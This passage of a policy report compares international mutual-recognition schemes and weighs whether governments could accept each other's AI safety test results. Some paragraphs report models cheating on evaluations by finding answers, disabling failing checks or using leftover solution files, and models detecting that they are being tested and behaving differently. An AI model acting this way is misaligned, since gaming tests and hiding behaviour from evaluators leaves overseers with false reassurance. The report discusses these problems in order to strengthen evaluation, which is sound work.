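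The programme avoided the difficulty that had stopped the 1998 annex. The five countries did not have to treat their rules as equivalent or sort devices into the same classes, because the auditor adds each country's requirements to the common list. This makes the audit longer, but one long visit is less disruptive than several separate ones. The common part of the audit grew in February 2026, when the FDA aligned its quality rules with ISO 13485. The EU has remained an observer.

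### IT security: a cap on what members recognise

Some schemes cover the final certificate as well as the test results. Common Criteria is an international set of rules for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory evaluates the product, and a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. American, Canadian and European agencies began merging their rules in 1993. In 1998, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to recognise each other's certificates.

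About thirty countries now take part. Authorising members issue certificates and accept those of others, while consuming members only accept them. Finland, for example, can use German certificates without paying for its own certification body. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 and became a consuming member.

A country that wants to issue certificates must first let experts from other members watch it evaluate and certify a product. Other members then reassess its certification body about every five years. A consuming member, which accepts certificates but doesn't issue them, faces no such checks because no other member relies on its work. But it has no laboratories or certifiers of its own in the scheme, so it is less able to judge the certificates it accepts.

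The members recognise certificates only up to a certain level. Common Criteria has seven assurance levels, from basic checks at level 1 to mathematical verification of the design at level 7. The levels describe how thoroughly the evaluators examined a product, not how secure it is. In 1998, the cap was level 4. In 2014, the members lowered it to level 2 for most products and kept level 4 only for those evaluated against requirements that members had developed together.

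They lowered the cap so that a different laboratory could reproduce the results. More thorough evaluations depend more on the evaluator's judgement, so two good laboratories may reach different conclusions about the same product. A common set of requirements reduces this problem by specifying what the laboratory has to test. Recognition went furthest among a smaller group of European countries that had worked together closely and shared detailed methods. They recognised certificates up to level 7 for smart cards and similar devices.

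The arrangement also has an exception for national security. A member may refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with its own laws, particularly if the product will protect classified information. A defence ministry can therefore demand its own evaluation of a product that the rest of the government buys on the basis of a foreign certificate. The exception removes some of the most sensitive uses from the scheme, but intelligence and security agencies would probably not have joined without it.

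### Aircraft: validation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft regulators rely heavily on each other's work but make their own final decisions. A new airliner needs a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets safety rules. The regulator in the manufacturer's home country does most of the examining, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines Boeing's aircraft and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examines Airbus's. The other regulator then validates the design, meaning it does a more limited review and issues its own certificate.

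The current US–EU agreement dates from 2008 and took effect in 2011. Under it, the validating regulator focuses on differences between the two sets of rules and on new or unusual features, and mostly accepts the other regulator's findings on the rest. Many simple parts and repairs need no second review. For a whole aircraft, each regulator still makes its own decision, so the arrangement is closer to reliance than to full mutual recognition.

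The system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017 and EASA validated the same month. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently.

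EASA's limited review had not prevented the error from spreading to Europe. A more thorough one might have, but this is uncertain, because a second regulator also depends on what the manufacturer reveals about its design. What the case shows more clearly is how a regulator can withdraw its trust. EASA grounded the MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then set four conditions for the aircraft's return:

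- EASA itself would approve the design changes, without delegating this to the FAA.
- EASA would complete its own, broader review of the design.
- Investigators would have to understand the two accidents well enough.
- Pilots would need adequate training.

EASA's engineers looked beyond MCAS to the rest of the flight controls, and its pilots flew their own test flights in September 2020. The FAA lifted its grounding on 18 November 2020, and EASA followed on 27 January 2021. Their conditions were similar but not identical. For example, EASA allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by disconnecting it, and temporarily barred the aircraft from certain high-precision landings.

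The agreement survived the separate review. The two regulators continued to validate each other's aircraft, though EASA said it would look more closely at American designs. This suggests that mutual recognition can survive a serious failure if members are free to stop relying on each other for a particular product. EASA could use that freedom because its own engineers and test pilots could evaluate an airliner. A regulator that had stopped doing such work could have grounded the MAX just as quickly, but would have had to wait for someone else to decide when the aircraft could fly again.

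### Conditions that recur

The schemes took between three and 25 years to set up, depending on where one starts counting.

| Scheme | Starting point | In operation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical test data | OECD decision, 1981 | Rules on monitoring, 1989 | 8 |
| US–EU telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility | Start of talks, about 1994 | End of transition, about 2000 | 6 |
| US–EU medicines inspections | Start of talks, about 1994 | 2017, complete in 2019 | 23 to 25 |
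| Medical device audits | Start of planning, 2012 | 2017 | 5 |
| Common Criteria | Start of work on common rules, 1993 | 1998 | 5 |
| US–EU aircraft validation | Signature, 2008 | 2011 | 3 |

The aircraft figure understates the time usually needed, because the United States already had agreements with individual European countries. From 1981, countries had to accept each other's chemical data by law, but the common rules for checking laboratories came later. Most schemes took at least five years, even when the governments were friendly and the industry wanted a deal.

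**Common test methods** mattered in nearly every case. Chemical laboratories follow the same guidelines, device auditors start from the same standard, and Common Criteria members recognise more of each other's evaluations where they have written the requirements together. The United States and the EU had already aligned their marine equipment rules with those of the International Maritime Organization before they made their later agreement on that equipment. Their 1998 agreement did not rely on common rules, and it worked best in telecoms, where international standards served the same purpose. Common methods don't have to cover everything, since countries can add their own requirements to the device audit.

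**Audits of the testers** are just as common. The OECD has inspectors from other countries watch a national inspection, the FDA assessed 28 European authorities, and Common Criteria members watch a newcomer certify a product. In each case, someone observed the work or examined how the authority did it, rather than relying on a description. These audits have to be repeated because staff leave and budgets shrink. The interval ranges from about a year for some device auditors to ten years for chemical monitoring programmes.

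**Similar levels of protection** matter more when countries accept each other's certificates than when they accept only each other's data. Two countries that disagree about how dangerous a pesticide may be can still use the same study, since each makes its own decision, but they can't easily accept each other's permission to sell the pesticide. For medicines, the FDA and the EU had to establish that their inspections achieved equivalent results. The regulators in the device programme avoided this requirement because they share only the audit, and each makes its own decision based on the report.

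**A right to withdraw** takes several forms. The 1998 agreement let either side suspend a laboratory or leave. Medicines regulators can still inspect a factory themselves, Common Criteria members can refuse a certificate for classified uses, and EASA carried out its own review of the Boeing 737 MAX. The OECD's chemicals system restricts governments the most, because a member can't demand that a company repeat a valid study. But accepting data commits a government to less than accepting a certificate or an approval would, and a country that dislikes the results can still ban the chemical.

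## What would governments need before accepting each other's AI test results?

Governments that accept each other's chemical studies, factory inspections or security certificates usually share test methods, check each other's testers, accept similar levels of risk and keep a way to refuse a result. For AI, they have begun to agree on methods, but they have no system for checking testers and no common view of how much risk to accept. Unlike a pesticide, a model may also change within weeks of the test. Governments can already use each other's AI test results as evidence, but they aren't ready to accept most of them as their own.

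### What the Network has agreed about methods

In December 2025, the Network's members met researchers and companies in San Diego to work out where they agreed. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points:

- Every evaluation needs a clear objective.
- Evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
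- Test conditions should suit the purpose, which may be to measure a model's best performance or its everyday performance.
- Evaluators should check the quality of their work even when resources are short.
- A report should describe each evaluation separately.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Results should be statistically sound and apply outside the test.
- Evaluators should consider different languages and cultures.

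These points are sensible but general. An institute could follow nearly all of them and still wrongly reassure other governments, for example if its team had little skill at getting a model to perform well.

The members left five questions open: whether to base tests on a theory of how a capability leads to harm, what to do first when resources are short, what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems as well as models. They had not settled what a report would contain, which is what a government most needs to know before relying on someone else's report.

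The Network completed its first guidance document in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is much more specific. Under its guidance, evaluators should score every model's answers by the same criteria, but may vary the prompts if they want to find out the best a model can do. They should also tune their prompts on one set of questions and report the score on another, because otherwise the score partly measures how well the prompts fit the questions used for tuning. As a starting point, it suggests 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, plus a handful for early exploration.

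Evaluators should also keep full logs and record the exact model version, the company that ran it, the test code and all the settings. With these records, a second institute could trace an odd score to its cause, as three institutes did with Singapore's maths result in the Network's pilot.

The guidance covers only existing automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, assessments by subject experts, studies of how much a model helps real people do something harmful, and how to interpret results. The tests governments agree on most are therefore the least important for national security. CAISI and AISI found weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent through expert attacks, which the guidance does not cover. The Network plans to focus particularly on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in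 AI measurement* (2026).

Formal international standards are even further from covering such tests. NIST has outlined a standard for AI testing that would help organisations choose an approach but would not prescribe methods, because they are changing too fast. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that international standards bodies typically revise a standard every five years. At OpenAI's release pace in the summer of 2026, one developer could release about 26 models in that time.

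The United States should find the Network's guidance easy to accept, because much of it builds on NIST's own. But NIST says CAISI will use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests", so members may agree on methods and still want different things from them.

### Why two careful testers can get different results

A model's score depends on how hard the tester works to bring out its abilities, a process evaluators call elicitation. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of independent attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will measure a 5% chance of success. With 10 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 40%, and with 50 attempts it is 92%. All three figures are correct, but a government can't interpret any of them without knowing the number of attempts.

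Computing power has a similar effect. NAAIMES refers evaluators to UK AISI research in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they had larger computing budgets. Skill is harder to record than attempts or budgets. CAISI's experts had to combine methods from two fields to exploit ChatGPT Agent, and a record of hours worked would not have shown another government whether a team could do that.

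A foreign test result is easier to accept when it shows a dangerous capability than when it finds none. If a team gets a model to break into a network, the model can do it regardless of who ran the test, but if the team fails, a better team might still succeed. Governments could reasonably act on each other's warnings before they are ready to accept each other's reassuring results.

Alarming results can also be wrong, because models sometimes get high scores by cheating. NAAIMES mentions models that look up the answers online, switch off checks they are failing, or find solution files left in the test environment. A second institute can look for these shortcuts in the logs, which takes much less time than rerunning the test.

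Models may also behave differently when something in the input suggests that they are being tested. The guidance says evaluators should report when a model writes that it suspects a test, but warns that a model may detect a test without mentioning it. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent had identified the institute by name from inside a closed test environment. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, a second institute that runs a similar test will get the same false reassurance. Because the two results would agree, other governments might trust them more than they should.

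A model's name may not show exactly what was tested, because different companies may run the same model with different limits on text length, or in a compressed form that needs less computing power but performs worse. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare their early scores with published ones and investigate large differences. An unreleased model may have no published scores.

### Who checks the testers?

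OECD members inspect each other's programmes for monitoring chemical laboratories, but no international body inspects AI institutes in a similar way. The EU code of practice expects developers to use qualified external evaluators, but the European Commission has said the EU AI Office is still consulting experts on what qualifications and independence to require.

Evaluators have written some conditions themselves in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions in outside evaluations. It covers evaluators' independence, depth of access and transparency, according to *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026). A foreign government could use such a standard to reject weak evidence quickly. For example, SecureBio had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra, but under AEF-1 at least 20 are often necessary, so a government would know to put less weight on what that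 test didn't find.

AEF-1 is less useful for judging a testing team's skill. A team with five weeks, deep access and no conflict of interest can still miss an obvious flaw. Government institutes also have a conflict of interest that a funding check may not reveal, since their own government may want a domestic company to succeed.

Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, wants the Commission to endorse minimum conditions based on AEF-1 and to start an accreditation process that a new evaluator could complete in six months. That would be quick compared with other industries, where most recognition schemes took at least five years to set up. He acknowledges that few evaluators are qualified and that the same people may have to do the tests and assess each other.

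Institutes could also compare their skills by testing the same model. The Network's joint exercises come close to this, but they were meant to improve methods, not to grade institutes. A grading exercise could use a model in which the organisers had planted weaknesses. If one institute found 15 of 20 and another found 6, other governments would know whose reassurance to trust more. The model would not have to be secret or new, so the exercise need not take up a developer's time before a launch. However, an institute that did badly might not want the scores published.

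Many governments have little testing capacity to compare. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Zeng Yi of Beijing's AI safety institute and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the report, which finds that most of these countries have relatively well-prepared institutions but are weaker at evaluating AI and verifying compliance. It also calls for safety tests that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Beijing's institute is outside the Network, so interest in comparable results extends beyond the Network's members.

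*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes checking governments instead of individual testers. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify that a country's oversight of AI meets international standards, but it would not certify companies or AI projects. To enforce the standards, states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries.

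A single shared check of each country, as in the chemicals system, would take far less work than having every government assess every other. A certified government could also change how it tests without asking each partner to agree.

But a country's certificate would reveal little about a particular model. It would also be hard to keep up to date, because an institute can lose staff or independence faster than an international body can reassess it. CAISI, for example, had no permanent leader in November 2026. The import ban is the hardest part to imagine in practice, because companies everywhere use American AI in their work. If the United States declined to take part, other countries would have to ban a large share of their imports or leave the standard unenforced.

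### Accepting the measurement but not the risk

Two governments can agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether that is acceptable. A country whose hospitals run old software may want to delay the release of a model that another country would allow.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares the rules of twenty governments, including the EU, South Korea and Singapore. Almost all address the same four functions in similar terms, but they differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen define which general-purpose AI they cover. Fifteen of these, including Singapore, use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself, with a numerical threshold. Governments can therefore differ on whether their rules cover a model at all, even before they compare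 test results.

These differences are in the rules, which are imperfect evidence of how much risk governments will accept, because a government with strict rules may enforce them loosely. But the comparison gives no reason to think that one government's approval of a model could replace another's.

Governments also have not agreed on how much testing is enough. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) presents work co-authored by the EU AI Office on how to learn about risks without overburdening developers, and describes the question as "not straightforward". If one government considers a week of automated tests enough and another wants a month of expert attacks, the second will have reason to reject the first's results, even if both would accept the same level of risk.

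*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggests that different groups of countries should agree on different things. Like-minded governments would agree on safety thresholds among themselves, because thresholds reflect values and appetite for risk. A group that included the United States and China could agree on plans for responding to incidents.

### When the model changes after the test

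A test result describes one version of a model with particular safeguards and tools. The table shows which parts of a result are likely to remain valid after common changes.

| Change after the test | What still holds | What needs a new test |
|---|---|---|
| The developer repairs a filter | Measurements made with filters off | How hard it is to get past the filters |
| The developer trains the model further | Old scores, as a rough guide | Capabilities and safeguards |
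| The model gets new tools, such as a web browser | What it can do without them | What it can do with them |
| Users can spend more computing power per task | Scores at the old limit | Scores at the new limit |
| Someone finds a better way to prompt the model | The old score, as a minimum | The best achievable score |

The last two can happen without any change to the model, so a reassuring test result can later become wrong. This rarely happens with an unchanged electric heater.

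Sharing a report also takes time. OpenAI's two big releases in the summer of 2026 were 49 weekdays apart. If a second government had needed 20 weekdays after the first release to obtain, read and discuss a report, it would have used about two-fifths of the time before the next release.

An old test result still has some use because open-weight models' hacking skills are only months behind those of closed models. A test of a closed model therefore gives governments some warning of what anyone may soon be able to download.

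Institutes could deal with ageing results by stating which changes would invalidate them. A developer that made such a change would then have to tell every government relying on the result. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* is already a step towards this, since its signatories recognise that evaluation continues throughout a model's life and that they need to keep assessing whether their safeguards work. But a developer that has only a voluntary agreement with CAISI or AISI may have no duty to inform a third government.

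### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies made some commitments on these problems at a meeting hosted by France's president, Emmanuel Macron. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text, and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists nine governments and nine companies that signed.

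The declaration commits policymakers, researchers and developers to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Common standards, tools and methods would support the framework, with a focus on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. The signatories also recognise that the Network can help make methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions.

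The signatories' most concrete commitment is to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The repository could include methods for attacking models, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results.

A standard format would address one of the questions the Network left open in February. But the declaration sets no deadline, doesn't describe the format, and doesn't name anyone to run the repository or decide what counts as sensitive. A public collection of attack methods would have to leave out the details that make the attacks work, and another institute would need those details to repeat the test.

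Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. Those practices include giving a tester four days to test a model, so the promise doesn't clearly require a developer to change anything.

| Group | Signed, according to the Dutch government | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Network members | Canada, France, Japan, United Kingdom | Australia, EU, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United States |
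| Developers with CAISI agreements | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, xAI |
| Other governments | Bahrain, Finland, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone | China, among others |
| Other companies | Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Synthesia | Meta, among others |

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists six countries and ten companies as signatories, including the company Sakana AI but not Britain, Japan or Sierra Leone. The Dutch list is official, so it is probably the better guide. Neither list includes the United States, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Stanciuc also notes that the signatories did not agree on any shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

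Canada and Japan can publish results in a common format even though the US government has not signed the framework. But most unreleased frontier models are American, so without the US the framework can't assure other countries that they will see results before a model launches.

### May the EU AI Office rely on foreign results?

The EU AI Office can probably use a foreign institute's results as evidence, but the AI Act doesn't require it to accept them. Article 92, as published by the European Commission, says the office "may" evaluate a model, so evaluation is optional. To check whether a developer is complying, the office may evaluate only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It could therefore ask the developer for AISI's report on a model and, if the report gave enough information, not run its own test.

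An alarming foreign result could also lead the office to start an evaluation. Article 92 lets it investigate systemic risks "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and those words allow for other reasons.

The Act comes closer to mutual recognition for high-risk AI systems, such as some software for choosing job applicants. Article 39 allows testing bodies from other countries to assess these systems under EU rules if the EU has an agreement with their government. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent.

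The European Commission could in theory appoint a foreign institute as an independent expert, since the rules it adopted in July 2026 don't expressly exclude one. But the Commission has to consider an expert's ties to AI developers, and the agreements that give AISI its access might count against it. EU law also requires an appointed expert to keep what it learns confidential, which could be difficult for an institute that reports to another government.

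Developers could bring in foreign results more simply, by including AISI's findings in the evidence they give the EU AI Office. CSET explains that the Act makes the developers of the most advanced models responsible for evaluating them. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* often sets state-of-the-art methods as the minimum for signatories, and NAAIMES notes that it requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. A one-page summary from a foreign institute would not show that its tests met these standards.

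Sending results in the other direction may be harder. Article 78, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, refers to confidentiality arrangements with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU. AISI and CAISI test models but don't regulate them, so it is unclear whether either would qualify.

### What one institute would have to tell another

Suppose AISI tests an unreleased model's ability to attack company networks, and Canada's institute wants to rely on the result. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by that institute, indicates what Canada would want to know. It recommends that evaluators explain the purpose and method of a test, identify the model and its settings, describe the limits of the results, and disclose conflicts of interest.

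The table combines these items with the records that NAAIMES recommends. The entries are invented, and the last column shows what AISI would probably have to remove before publishing the report.

| Item | Entry in the full report | What secrecy would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Can the model break into a company network without expert help? | Nothing |
| Model version | Version of 3 March, run by the developer | Its internal name and, before launch, its existence |
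| Access | API for 15 business days, no access to weights | Details of the developer's private tools |
| Safeguards | Filters off, and a version that doesn't refuse | How the filters work |
| Effort | 40 tasks, 10 attempts at each, prompts tuned on other tasks | The tasks and the most effective prompts |
| Scoring | Automatic, with human checks of 80 attempts | Answers and parts of the scoring code |
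| Result and uncertainty | 25 tasks solved at least once (63%), 95% confidence interval 47–76% | Nothing after launch, perhaps everything before |
| Limits | No human defenders; the model mentioned a test in 6 attempts | Flaws that the developer hasn't fixed |
| Conflicts of interest | The developer saw a draft and paid nothing | Commercial terms of the agreement |
| Logs | Full records of all 400 attempts | Nearly everything |

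After launch, the public version would still describe how AISI tested the model but would omit most of the evidence that AISI did so correctly. Canada could see that AISI made ten attempts per task with the filters off, but could not check whether the model had cheated, whether the tasks were realistic or whether the automatic scoring was right.

ISED suggests giving the public enough information to understand the result, letting trusted governments see more sensitive material under suitable controls, and giving the developer the details it needs to fix problems. Results that explain how to get past safeguards could be sent securely to members of the Network. Canada would then get much of what the public version leaves out, though the developer might have to agree and a rule on classified information might prevent it. AISI could also let two Canadian evaluators read the logs in London, so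 that Canada could check the work without holding a copy.

The uncertainty in AISI's result determines whether Canada needs another test. Suppose Canada considers a model dangerous when it can solve more than 40% of such tasks. The whole range from 47% to 76% is above that limit, so Canada can act on AISI's result. If the limit were 60%, the range would include values on both sides, and Canada would want more evidence.

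ISED gives a similar warning about comparing models. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a score of 87 doesn't show that another model is better. If each model answered its own random set of questions, each would need to answer roughly 600 before a four-point gap became statistically significant.

Christoph proposes that the Network agree on such a list of minimum contents, so that a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could read one report and decide whether it met local requirements. He wants the EU to start, because its code already requires developers to document their tests in detail. If the EU AI Office set a common format, a developer could reuse its European documents elsewhere instead of preparing separate packages (five in his example). Institutes could still use different methods, since only the reports would have to match.

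This would reduce paperwork more than testing. Developers write the model reports that the EU code requires, so a government that reuses one is largely relying on the company, except where independent evaluators contributed. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies only have to publish summaries of these reports, with high-level descriptions of the results. Christoph expects the idea to appeal most to countries that import AI, while countries that want their own AI industry may prefer to build their own testing capacity even if it costs more.

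### Full recognition or reliance?

Canada could recognise AISI's result as its own, or rely on it as evidence and decide for itself.

| | Mutual recognition | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| What Canada promises | To accept results that meet agreed conditions | Nothing in advance |
| What both sides need first | Common methods, checks on testers and a formal agreement | A detailed report and permission to share it |
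| Further tests | Only under agreed exceptions | Whenever Canada wants them and can get access |
| Benefit to the developer | It knows in advance which tests it won't have to repeat | Fewer tests, but no guarantee |
| If AISI makes a mistake | Canada probably repeats it | Canada may notice, if it reads the report critically |

Recognition would help developers more, because they could plan around it. It would also stop a government from asking for a repeat test just to train its staff or to show that it was doing something. But recognition depends on conditions that governments haven't met for the tests that matter most.

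Governments also need a definite output to recognise. As far as is publicly known, CAISI and AISI don't certify models or approve releases, so another government could recognise only their measurements.

Governments can begin relying on each other's results sooner and still save the developer much of the work. In the earlier invented example, the developer spent 360 person-days supporting ten separate testers, and would have spent 90 supporting one. If nine governments relied on the tenth's results, but three of them still wanted a short test of their own at 15 person-days each, the total would be 135. There would be no saving if all nine asked for their own full tests after reading the tenth government's report.

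Reliance also has a weakness, because a government without skilled evaluators may accept every report it gets while still describing the decision as its own. It also has little recourse if it stops trusting the reports, since most governments can't make a developer hand over an unreleased model. Europe's aviation regulator, by contrast, could ground the Boeing 737 MAX and examine it again.

Governments could combine the two by recognising results only from a few automated tests that they have agreed on in detail. They would promise not to ask a developer to repeat those tests on the same version of a model, and would rely on each other's reports for everything else. The chemicals system is similar in that governments accept each other's data but make their own decisions. The Network's guidance gives them a basis for such an agreement. The savings would be modest at first, because automated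 tests are the quickest to run and most of the burden comes from expert attacks, whose results governments aren't yet ready to recognise.
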